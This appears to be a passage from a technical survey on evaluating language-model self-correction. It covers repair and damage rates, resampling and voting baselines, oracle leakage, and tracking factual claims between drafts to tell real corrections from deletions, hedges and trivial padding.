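| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
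| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

On the puzzles, the gains were large, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the items from right to wrong. Mistral had this highest figure, but it got only 34.6% of the puzzles right at first, so its damage rate was about 6% of its initially correct answers.

Gemini Pro (2.5 Pro on the exam, 3 Pro Preview on the puzzles) gained about one point on the exam, which was not statistically significant, although about 20% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Its repair rate was 16% and its damage rate was 27%. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly, but got 17 of those wrong after revision. Its revised answers were right on 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly and 12% of those it had first answered incorrectly. The factor α is the difference between these two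 shares, only about 0.1, so the revised answers depended little on the first ones. This looks more like a second try than a correction, but testing that would require a comparison with fresh answers.

Factual questions probably resemble the exam more than the puzzles, because a model can't check a Nobel Prize winner's name against the question the way it can check an assignment against a clause. Stav and colleagues also had two language models score the 23 sub-tasks of a reasoning benchmark, BBEH, for how easy it is to verify an answer without looking anything up. The average gain from self-correction correlated with that score (Spearman's ρ = 0.65). Sports questions scored 17 out of 100 for ease of verification, and self-correction lowered accuracy on them by 2.5 points.

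### Newer models and harder errors

In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) counted repairs and new errors for more recent models. In each problem, a model tries to pick the best of four designs for a system that runs language models, given evidence from a simulator with a deliberately inserted flaw. In half of the problems the flaw leads the simulator to recommend the wrong design, and in the other half the recommendation is right despite the flaw. Each model made 174 choices, three for each of 58 problems, and then reviewed them.

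| Model | Right before | Repaired | Damaged | Right after | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 | 36% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87 | 16 | 1 | 102 | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 | 1 | 150 | 38% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 | 67% | 1% |

Terra and Luna repaired almost the same number of choices, but Terra's new errors cancelled nearly all of its repairs. The three GPT-5.6 models made all their repairs on problems where the simulator was wrong and all their new errors on problems where it was right. A model that simply relied less on the simulator during review would produce the same pattern, even if it were no better at telling when the simulator was wrong.

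The repairs may also be partly due to the models opening files during the review that they had skipped before. GPT-5.6 Sol read the flawed code in only 4% of first turns but in 80% of conversations overall. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run an independent second attempt for comparison.

Counts of repaired errors can help test the claim that stronger models make errors that are harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked them to revise their wrong answers. DeepSeek-Chat, which answered 94% of the problems correctly, repaired five of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 repaired 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 43 of 148 (29%). Li's explanation is that weak models make arithmetic mistakes, which they can catch on review, while strong models misread the problem or set it up wrongly.

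The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek, 6% to 35%, includes the other two rates, and the models classified their own errors. In SIRIS, GPT-6 Astra had the highest initial accuracy and repaired the largest share of its errors among the models in the table. A strong model can also lose accuracy even if its errors are not unusually hard to repair, because at the same damage rate it must repair a larger share of them to break even. Li revised only wrong answers, so the experiment could not measure how often revision damages correct ones.

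### When the formula breaks down

The formula for repeated rounds assumes that both rates stay constant. Yang and colleagues checked this on Llama3-8B-Instruct and found that the rates changed little, but the repair rate should fall over time when some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose a model has 30 wrong answers, can repair 15 of them with a 40% chance per round, can never repair the other 15, and never makes a correct answer wrong. It repairs six in the first round on average, a rate of 20%. Nine of the remaining 24 are still repairable, so the next round repairs 3.6 on average, or 15%. The formula with a constant 20% rate would predict that the model eventually repairs every error, when at least 15 will always remain.

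Li's results offer weak evidence of such drift. If the one-round repair rates had held for three rounds, with no damage, DeepSeek would have repaired 42% of its errors, GPT-3.5 61% and Claude 3 Haiku 64%. In a separate test with up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, the models repaired 20%, 68% and 61%, respectively. DeepSeek fell well short, but its 20% represents only six of 30 errors, and the procedure differed from the one-round test.

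The rates also change with the wording of the review prompt. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B-Instruct the BoolQ questions again, the model repaired 29.8% of its errors and damaged 14.0% of its right answers. A prompt that urged criticism raised these rates to 62.3% and 45.4%, which lowers the limit from 68% to 58%. Zhang compared five review prompts on the same first BoolQ answers from 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and stronger encouragement to switch answers increased damage more than repairs.

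Predictions can also be less accurate when the mix of questions changes. Reitich estimated both rates on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity, with one model re-solving each problem after seeing another model's solution. On new problems with the same mix, the rates predicted the final accuracy to within 0.8 points on average. When Reitich reweighted the results to a single level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

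The formula also assumes that the model sees only its latest answer. That was true in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, but Madaan and colleagues' Self-Refine puts every earlier draft and critique into the prompt, so the chance of a repair can depend on what the model has already tried. Even without that history, the formula treats all wrong answers alike, although a model may notice an absurd answer more readily than one that is nearly right. Reitich tested this simplification on a chain of two revision steps by different models. Combining the rates of the two steps gave transition probabilities that differed from the directly measured ones by two to six percentage points on average, and by up to 13 for one group of problems. An evaluator who wants the error rate after three rounds should therefore run and grade all three.

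The formula requires the same items in every round, each graded right or wrong. Stav and colleagues left out any question for which a model returned no response, whether because of a timeout or a refusal. Gemini Pro's published exam percentages match a total of 161 questions, with 17 answers repaired and 15 damaged, rather than the nominal 200. If refusals were among the missing responses, researchers measuring hallucination would want to count them. Adding abstention as a third grade increases the possible outcomes from four to nine, and the error rate no longer equals one minus the accuracy.

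Long answers break this assumption altogether, because claims appear and vanish between drafts. Suppose a first answer contains 14 true claims and six false ones, and revision does the following:

| First answer | True in revised answer | False in revised answer | Absent from revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 true claims | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 false claims | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Not in first answer | 1 | 1 | – |

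The revised answer has 15 true claims and three false ones, so the hallucination rate falls from 30% to 16.7%. The repair rate depends on what the evaluator does with the three deleted falsehoods. It is 33% if they count as unrepaired, 67% if they leave the denominator, and 83% if deletion counts as repair. The new false claim affects none of these figures, nor the damage rate, because it has no earlier version to compare with. The number of false claims still adds up, but only with two more terms:

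false after = false before − repaired − deleted + damaged + newly added

Here that is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 + 1 = 3. An evaluator can restore the four outcomes by grading each whole answer as error-free or not, since the set of questions stays fixed. Deleting the only false claim in an answer then counts as a repair.

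## Separating revision from a second try

A repair rate above zero doesn't show that a model found any mistakes. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so some wrong answers become right when the model answers again. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions: 500 easy ones, which it gets right 95% of the time, and 500 hard ones, which it gets right 40% of the time. On average, 675 answers are right. If the model then answers every question again without seeing its first answers, about 144 wrong answers become right and 144 right answers become wrong, for a repair rate of 44% and a damage rate of 21%.

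Accuracy stays at 67.5% because both sets of answers come from the same distribution. Chance therefore can't explain a reliable gain in accuracy over all questions, but it can explain much of a repair rate. It also raises accuracy when someone keeps the changes that correct an answer and discards those that make a correct answer wrong.

### Four comparison conditions

To find out what review contributes, an evaluator can run the same questions under other conditions and compare the results.

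| Condition | What the model does | What the condition rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | Answers again without seeing its first answer | Luck on a second draw |
| Majority vote at equal cost | Answers several times, at the cost of the review; the most common answer stands | A benefit that any use of the extra computation would bring |
| Neutral repeat | Sees the question and its first answer again, with no hint of an error | A benefit from simply having another turn |
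| Even-handed challenge | Reads "your answer is wrong" equally often after right and wrong answers | Information leaked by the choice of which answers to challenge |

The fresh sample needs the same prompt and settings as the first answer. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model mostly repeats itself, so the fresh sample is nearly useless and the neutral repeat becomes more important.

The last condition matters because a challenge can reveal which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, but replaces any answer a user disputes with one of the other three options at random. If the evaluator challenges only the 30 wrong answers, ten become right on average and accuracy rises to 80%, even though the evaluator, not the model, detected the errors. If the evaluator challenges all 100, the model still corrects ten on average but loses all 70 right answers, and accuracy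 falls to 10%.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) combines several such conditions in a test of small programming models. After a failed attempt, a model either tried again blind, saw its failed program with placebo feedback, or saw it with real feedback from running the code. Real feedback beat the placebo by at most 2.6 percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant at any of the three model sizes. The models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters scored 6.1 and 6.9 points lower, respectively, with the placebo than when retrying blind, so seeing their own failed work made them do worse. A before-and-after score could not have shown this, because repeated attempts raise the pass rate in all three conditions.

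### Oracle stopping and the dispute of 2023 and 2024

Using the answer key to decide when to stop revising makes guessing look like improvement. If someone guesses at random among four options each time and keeps guessing until the answer is right, the share of questions answered correctly within *n* guesses is 1 − 0.75ⁿ.

| Guesses allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stopping when right | 25% | 44% | 58% | 68% | 76% |
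| Correct, without the answer key | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

This is the earlier formula for repeated rounds with no damage and a repair rate of 25%. Someone who never repeats a rejected option improves faster and reaches 100% by the fourth guess.

Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 how much this could matter in published work. They reproduced the large gains two earlier papers had reported with oracle stopping, then repeated the tests without the answer key. They used GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (five-option questions about everyday situations), and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

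| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Up to two rounds, with oracle | One round, no oracle | Two rounds, no oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

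Guessing would account for most of the largest oracle gain. After a wrong first answer on CommonSenseQA, four options remain, so two random guesses without repeats would find the right one half the time. GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its errors there, slightly better than guessing, and GPT-4 corrected 19%, far worse than guessing.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that the review prompt and the temperature were to blame for the scores without the oracle. The prompt had told the model to "find problems with your answer", which suggests that there are problems, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete, had run at a temperature of 1. Liu and colleagues set the temperature to zero and asked the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate one. With the old prompt at zero temperature, GPT-3.5's accuracy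 on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.9% to 66.3%. With the neutral prompt it rose to 76.0%, a net gain of one question if the test used the full set of 1,221.

Over six datasets, the neutral prompt raised the average accuracy of all four models by 0.6 to 1.1 points, while the old prompt lowered that of three of them by 6 to 12 points. This is good evidence that the old prompt caused much of the drop in accuracy, but weaker evidence that review helps, because the experiments had no error bars, fresh samples or majority votes. One of the reply's comparisons also suggests that the gain may come from asking for reasoning rather than from review. When the first prompt did not ask GPT-3.5 to explain its reasoning, self-correction raised its accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.4% to 75.9%. Asking for reasoning in the first prompt gave the same 75.9% without any review.

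### Revision against fresh answers

Tao and colleagues ran the fresh-sample comparison directly, and also tested people on the same tasks. In the first pass, a person or model answers a question. In the second, they see the question together with an earlier answer and agree or disagree with it. The prompt attributes that answer to "another annotator" even when it is the reviser's own. There were three tasks:

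- **MalAlgoQA:** 709 questions that ask which of four rationales fits a given answer to a maths problem.
- **IMDb-Rating:** 908 film reviews, for which the reviser estimates the rating from 1 to 10.
- **TISER:** 250 questions about the timing of events, with free-text answers.

People improved on all three. Their average accuracy on MalAlgoQA rose from 83% to 88%, and their mean squared error on the film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00. The five models' accuracy on MalAlgoQA changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points, and all five got worse on the film ratings. However, only the models had a fresh-sample condition, and some of the human gain could come from practice, since the crowdworkers saw each question twice.

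For the models, Tao and colleagues repeated the evaluation ten times, comparing revised answers with fresh ones. The results for MalAlgoQA were:

| Model | Fresh answers | Revised answers | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 73.8% | 74.2% | −0.1 to +0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 76.7% | 76.2% | −2.0 to +1.0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 82.9% | 80.9% | −2.4 to −1.6 |
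| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 79.2% | −0.9 to +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% | 95.4% | −0.8 to +0.1 |

Revision was statistically indistinguishable from resampling for four of the five models and slightly worse for Claude. The intervals exclude a gain of more than about one point on these questions, though they reflect variation between runs, not between sets of questions. On the film ratings, revised answers were significantly worse than fresh ones for every model. A milder prompt, which asked for changes only where the model could identify a specific error, reduced this loss but did not eliminate it.

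By Tao and colleagues' own test, revision significantly beat fresh answers for Claude with TISER, at 54.8% against 53.0% (*p* = 0.002). They overlooked this exception when they wrote that revision never did so. The gain is small, and it is one of fifteen comparisons.

Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that revision and resampling are the same process. On MalAlgoQA, models revised their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that the models detect errors. But resampling produces a similar pattern, because most wrong answers are to hard questions, which models answer less consistently. In the 1,000-question example above, wrong answers change at least twice as often as right ones without any error detection. Comparing the ratio for revisions with the same ratio for fresh answers would show how much detection there is.

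In their oracle test, Tao and colleagues use the answer labels to tell a model when it is wrong. A model that then picks randomly from the other three options will be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its errors and Claude 37.2%. GPT-4o was at chance with 33.4%, while Mistral-Large and Llama corrected only about 17%. Tao and colleagues suggest that one bit of feedback often can't overcome a confident wrong belief.

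An oracle score can make a model look better at revising than it is. With an oracle, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 86.5%, but keeping its right answers and replacing the wrong ones with random guesses would have raised it to 86.7%.

Two newer models did no better without the oracle. Over five runs on MalAlgoQA, GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. These runs compared only the first and second passes, so they show that revision didn't help but not whether it was equivalent to resampling.

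### What the same computation would buy

A fresh answer costs less than a round of review, so the fairer test for a buyer compares revision with a majority vote among fresh answers (self-consistency) at equal cost. Huang and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read and criticize one another's answers. Two rounds of debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K, slightly above the 82.5% for a vote among three answers. But the debate used nine responses, and a vote among nine answers scored 88.2%.

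Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, matched compute more exactly by counting every token a method generates, including critiques. He drew 16 independent solutions per question and calculated the accuracy of voting among subsets of different sizes to find voting's accuracy at each method's token count. The tests covered up to seven methods on three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 150 questions from each of two maths benchmarks. In the 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting, and in ten the method was reliably worse.

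Self-Refine matched the score of a single solution in five of the six settings and fell below it in the other. On competition maths, the largest model (7 billion parameters) scored 66.7% both with a single solution, which used about 540 tokens per question, and after three rounds of critique and revision, which used about 2,600. Voting with about 2,600 tokens scored 73.0%.

Mirzaei also isolated the models' judgement by holding the solutions fixed. Each model generated eight solutions and chose the one it judged best, and he compared that choice with the most common answer among the same eight. The most common answer outperformed the model's choice by 8.0 and 11.3 points for the smallest model, but by 2.0 and 1.3 points for the largest, where the difference was not significant. Small models' failures at self-assessment may therefore be weak evidence about current frontier models.

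A method can also appear to work because it never revises an answer. Reflexion has a model judge its own answer and retry only if it judges the answer wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so it never retried, and its score came from a single attempt at each question. Evaluators should report how often a method triggers a revision.

Voting is harder to apply to hallucinations in long answers than to maths solutions, which can be compared by their final number. Two biographies rarely make the same set of claims, so someone would have to match the claims before counting them. Voting also doesn't remove a misconception that recurs across a model's answers. If a model names Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in 60% of its answers, voting will select him even more often.

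### Positive results on checkable tasks

Several recent experiments find gains from revision, mostly in maths and puzzles, where a model can check its work. The experiments differ in what they compared revision with. Stav and colleagues, for example, found large gains on puzzles but did not compare revision with sampling or voting.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) report the biggest improvement, in *Refining Over Resampling*. Their procedure generates eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of critique and correction, and then takes a majority vote. With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 58.0% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 29.4% for a majority vote among eight unrevised solutions. However, as the algorithm is described, the procedure makes 104 calls to the model, while the plain vote makes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the budgets are unequal.

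They also tested the procedure without the separate critique and still got 55.6%, so the critique accounts for only 2.4 points of the gain. Some of the remaining gain might come from formatting fixes, since *The Calibration Floor* (2026) finds that these can be mistaken for self-correction in small models.

A model trained to correct itself has done better with comparable compute. *PAG* (2025) describes a small model that learned through reinforcement learning to verify and revise its own solutions. On MATH500, eight solutions with one round of self-correction beat a vote among 32 solutions without it. The comparison counts solutions, not tokens, but with a quarter as many solutions, each could be somewhat longer without raising the total number of tokens.

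*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares correction with fresh sampling, using the same number of generations for each. A small trained network flags solutions that are probably wrong, and another chooses where to cut them off. The model keeps the text before the cut, receives the message "Resolve this concisely." and continues from there. Because a separate checker chooses what to redo, this is externally guided correction. Across four models and six maths benchmarks, 16 solutions with up to 16 corrections averaged 55.3% accuracy, compared with 37.1% for 32 fresh solutions.

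That 18-point gap makes the method look better than it is, because an average over 32 solutions is no higher than the expected accuracy of one. When the checker picked a single answer per question from each pool, the gap was 11 points, 63.0% against 52.0%. Replacing flagged solutions with fresh ones also gained less than correcting them, so the retained text helped. The tight token limit often cut off long solutions, so an instruction to be concise may simply have let the model finish. Doubling the limit reduced the method's lead over the best competing method from 16.2 points to 4.9.

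### Hints in the review prompt

The review prompt can also improve an answer by giving the model information missing from the first prompt. For *HaluEval-Wild*, Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) collected 500 difficult user queries and sorted them into five types, including requests for information the model can't have and questions that contain an error. They compared direct answers with two kinds of self-reflection. In one, they only told the model to correct hallucinations. In the other, they also described the kind of hallucination that the query type tends to cause. Hallucination rates generally fell with plain self-reflection and fell further with the added description.

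The hint came from the benchmark's own labels, so it gave the model some of the information it was supposed to find by reviewing its answer. For the query "10 + 9 is 19 is incorrect, why?", the model learns from the hint that the query may contain a false statement. For requests the model cannot fulfil, the hint encourages it to say so, which the grader counts as free of hallucination. The plain version is the better measure of self-correction. An evaluator could measure the hint's value by adding it to the first prompt, and also by giving some queries the hint meant for a different type of query.

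Huang and colleagues found a similar leak in a Self-Refine test in which a model writes a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to use all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which were missing. In the original experiment, self-correction raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, their model covered 81.8% on the first try, and self-correction reduced this to 75.1%.

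### Models that revise before they answer

When a model checks its draft while reasoning, the first answer a user sees may already be revised. Stav and colleagues suggest this is one reason a strong model gained little from further review. If the developer makes the reasoning text available, an evaluator can look there for an earlier draft to use as the "before" answer.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reflection improved on the first answer for eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks. A language model found every candidate answer in the reasoning, and everything after the first candidate counted as reflection. Human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates they examined. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points over the first candidate. More than 90% of the steps from one candidate to the next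 left the answer unchanged or replaced a right answer with an equivalent one.

That last figure makes reflection look worse than it is because it includes right answers, which needed no correction. A repair rate for wrong first candidates would be more informative. Still, the small gain in accuracy agrees with *FoE* (2026), which reports that the first of several solutions in a reasoning model's output tends to be the best.

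These findings may not apply when a user asks for a review. When Jeon and colleagues inserted words such as "Wait" or longer instructions into a model's unfinished reasoning, success rates barely changed. Putting the same text in a new user message raised them substantially. Evaluators should therefore measure spontaneous reflection and prompted review separately.

A test of prompted review should use the same reasoning settings for the first answer, the revision and the fresh sample, and include reasoning tokens in each one's token count. If the model reasons at length only during the revision, any improvement may come entirely from the extra reasoning rather than from reviewing the first answer.

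## Telling corrected claims from reworded, weakened and deleted ones

To find out whether a revision corrected the false claims in a long answer or only removed or weakened them, an evaluator has to follow each claim from the first answer to the revised one.

### Following a claim from draft to draft

The procedure has five steps:

1. Extract the claims from both answers with the same program and settings.
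2. For each claim in the first answer, look for claims about the same fact in the revised answer.
3. Test whether each claim in a pair entails the other. Claim A entails claim B if B must be true whenever A is.
4. Check every claim in both answers against the same evidence.
5. Assign each claim a fate, meaning a label for what the revision did to it.

If the original and revised claims entail each other, the model kept or reworded the original. If the original entails the revised claim but not the reverse, the model weakened the claim. If only the revised claim entails the original, the model added detail that needs to be checked separately. If the two claims cannot both be true, the revision is either a correction or a new mistake, depending on the evidence.

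As an example, take a short biography of Jon Fosse, the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature, who was born in Haugesund, Norway.

| Fate | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Fosse won the Nobel Prize in 2021. | Fosse won the Nobel Prize in 2023. |
| Reworded | Fosse won the Nobel Prize in 2021. | The Nobel Prize of 2021 went to Fosse. |
| Hedged | Fosse won the Nobel Prize in 2021. | Fosse may have won the Nobel Prize in 2021. |
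| Narrowed | Fosse won the Nobel Prize in 2021. | Fosse has won a Nobel Prize. |
| Deleted | Fosse won the Nobel Prize in 2021. | (no mention of the prize) |
| Kept | Fosse was born in Haugesund. | Fosse was born in Haugesund. |
| Made false | Fosse was born in Haugesund. | Fosse was born in Bergen. |
| New true claim | – | Fosse writes in Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian. |
| New false claim | – | Fosse won the International Booker Prize in 2022. |

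True claims can also be reworded, hedged, narrowed or deleted, so the evaluator has to record whether each claim was originally true. If a revision changes the year from 2021 to 2019 and the claim is still false, the error counts as uncorrected. Hedging needs a separate check because an entailment test can mistake it for narrowing, since "Fosse won in 2021" entails "Fosse may have won in 2021".

A language model can do much of the matching. In *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare claims from English Wikipedia biographies with those from French, Chinese and Azerbaijani ones to find facts that the English versions lack. For each claim, their program finds up to five others with similar meanings. A language model then compares the claim with each one and decides whether the two are equivalent, contradictory or unrelated,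 whether one is more specific, or whether each adds something to the other. On 600 test pairs, a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 93.2% accuracy across these relations. Most of the pairs came from deliberate edits to matching claims, so real revisions may be harder to classify.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method to study how models revise paragraphs from research papers. Its tracker, also a language model, extracts claims only from the original. It then reads the whole revision and labels each original claim as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. This avoids matching two lists of claims, but it can't find new ones, so Liao and colleagues code the revised sentences separately for additions.

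### Where matching fails

Some apparent changes are errors from the extraction step. If a claim is in both drafts but the extraction program finds it in only one, it will look deleted or new. The best of five extraction programs that Song and colleagues adapted scored an F1 of 75% against human claim lists for English sentences, or 72% when only exact matches counted. An evaluator can estimate this noise by extracting claims twice from the same unrevised answer and comparing the two lists, since any label other than "kept" is then a mistake.

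One-to-one matching can record a deletion when a revision merges two claims. *ActReview* (2026), a paper on automated peer review, pairs generated claims with reference claims to maximize total similarity, using each claim at most once. This prevents double credit. But if a revision combines "Fosse was born in Haugesund" and "Fosse was born in 1959" into one sentence that the extractor treats as one claim, the method would record a deletion although both facts survive. Song and colleagues allow several matches and divide the credit among them. To classify what happened to each original claim, the evaluator can test whether the merged claim entails it.

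The reverse happens when one claim contains two facts. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives the example "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", where the source supports the possible prison term but not the date. Rewriting this as "She could face 15 years in prison" looks like narrowing if the evaluator treats the original as one claim, but like keeping a supported claim and deleting an unsupported one if the evaluator splits it in two. TriQua, the scoring program by Liu and colleagues, reduces this problem by marking which part of a claim is wrong.

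Changed numbers are easy to miss because they barely affect similarity scores. In Song and colleagues' test pairs, contradictory claims had an average similarity of 0.885, within the range for the different kinds of compatible claims (0.843 to 0.960). Unrelated claims averaged 0.359. Similarity can therefore show that two claims concern the same fact, but not whether they agree about it.

Tracking claims one at a time can also miss a change in what they imply together. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) calls true claims that mislead in combination "montage lies". Suppose a model writes that a drug trial stopped early for lack of funds and that three participants later died of unrelated causes. If it shortens this to "The trial stopped early. Three participants died.", every claim is still true, but readers will probably blame the drug. Someone needs to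 read both drafts in full to catch this.

Even with a fixed list of claims, trackers disagree about what happened to each claim. Liao and colleagues had their tracker label 762 claims a second time, and it gave the same label to 87% of them. Two other models agreed with the first run on 73% and 81%. Two PhD students reviewed 46 claims that the tracker had marked as retracted, plus 12 others, and agreed on only 18 retractions. All three tracking models found the most retractions in the same system's revisions, so comparisons between systems are probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

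### Four revisions with the same hallucination rate

Once every claim has a fate, four measures separate corrections from the other ways to lower a hallucination rate:

- **Share of initial errors corrected:** the repair rate, with deleted, hedged and narrowed claims counted as unrepaired.
- **Share of true claims retained:** initially true claims that the revision kept, reworded or made more specific without adding an error, divided by all initially true claims.
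- **New errors per answer:** claims made false plus new false claims.
- **Informative true claims:** true claims stated as fact in the revised answer, without repeats or trivial statements.

Suppose a first answer contains 18 informative true claims and 12 false ones, for a hallucination rate of 40%. Four revisions each lower the rate to 10%. The first corrects nine false claims. The second deletes ten. The third puts "possibly" before nine, and the grader stops flagging them but still counts them as claims. The fourth replaces nine with safe generalities, such as "He has had an interesting career."

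| Revision | Hallucination rate | Initial errors corrected | True claims retained | Informative true claims | Original errors still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12/30 = 40% | – | – | 18 | 12 |
| Corrects nine | 3/30 = 10% | 9 of 12 (75%) | 18 of 18 | 27 | 3 |
| Deletes ten | 2/20 = 10% | 0 of 12 | 18 of 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Hedges nine | 3/30 = 10% | 0 of 12 | 18 of 18 | 18 | 3 as fact, 9 hedged |
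| Generalizes nine | 3/30 = 10% | 0 of 12 | 18 of 18 | 18 | 3 |

None of the revisions adds an error, but only the correction gives the reader new information. F1@K, which combines precision with a target number of supported claims, would distinguish only the deletion from the correction. With K at 30, it rises from 0.60 for the original answer to 0.72 after deletion and 0.90 after correction. The hedged and generalized answers also score 0.90 if the grader counts their hedged and general claims as supported.

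The rate for the hedged answer depends on how the grader treats "possibly". If the grader ignores the word, the rate stays at 40%. If the grader drops hedged claims from both the numerator and the denominator, the rate is 3/21, or 14%. Automatic detectors may be more likely to flag hedged claims than plain ones. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detection methods flagged answers that expressed uncertainty more often than confidently wrong ones.

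Text length is a poor measure of the share of original claims a revision keeps. Liao and colleagues had four models review and revise the research paragraphs for three rounds. After the first round, 7% to 9% of the original claims had disappeared. By the end, 24% to 30% had disappeared, even though the paragraphs had grown to two or three times their original length. When three of the models only polished the text in each round, at most 2% disappeared, so errors in tracking the claims can't explain most of the losses.

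### What shorter answers lose

The results for Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 procedure in which a model writes factual questions about its own draft, show how much a reader can learn without tracking individual claims. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested it on Llama 65B, an early open model. In the version that worked best for biographies, the model answered each question without seeing the draft, compared the answers with the draft in a separate step, and then rewrote the text. Precision, measured with FActScore, rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, and the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3.

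Multiplying these averages gives roughly 9.3 supported facts per biography before and 8.8 after, while unsupported facts fell from 7.3 to 3.5. Precision therefore rose only because the text contained fewer unsupported facts. We can't tell from these totals whether the 8.8 supported facts were among the original 9.3, or whether the model corrected some facts and dropped others. Some of the shortening may also have come from the example answers in the prompts, which Dhuliawala and colleagues say largely determined the length of the output.

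The losses were larger when the model had to list people of a given profession born in a given city. The best version for this task raised precision from 0.17 to 0.36. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this "only a relatively small reduction", though it amounts to more than a third of the correct names.

On a third task, questions with several short answers, the procedure did supply missing facts. Precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50, and recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46, which deleting answers can't do. The improvement may come from asking about each fact separately. On the list task, about 17% of the names in the model's first lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly.

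Other procedures delete claims by design. *FactCorrector* (2026) prompts the model to correct claims it has evidence against and remove claims that the evidence can neither prove nor disprove. This can remove true claims about obscure subjects along with fabricated ones.

Mulakkayala and colleagues measured how much content deletion removes, using 916 answers based on supplied documents. A program split each answer into claims, and a language model checked them against the source. The repair procedure then deleted the claims that failed, replaced them with source text, or rewrote them, and it used deletion when a replacement failed. Deletion kept 62% of all claims, replacement kept 72% and rewriting kept 79%. Among the repaired answers, all three language models used as judges found the fewest hallucinated answers after deletion and the most after rewriting. One judge, for example, flagged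 91.4% of the original answers, 65.3% after deletion and 70.5% after rewriting.

Human annotators had already marked the unsupported passages in these answers, so the supported claims lost to deletion can be counted. Of the 6,921 claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could align with the annotations, 1,206 overlapped an unsupported passage. Deletion removed 1,035 of those, along with 1,549 claims that the annotators had not marked, and corrected none. This lowered the share of unsupported claims from 17.4% to 3.9%, but it also removed 27% of the supported claims. The alignment is approximate, but that loss is far too large to leave out of a report on the method.

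Counting characters or words would miss some of this damage. In one answer, the replacement method swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambiance for a source sentence about its menu. The study's measures count this as retained content, although the original fact is gone.

### Trivial claims and less specific ones

Adding claims that are nearly always true can lower a hallucination rate without making an answer more useful. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, give the example of a biography of Joe Biden that gets perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Their program, Core, selects which of the extracted claims to count before they are fact-checked.

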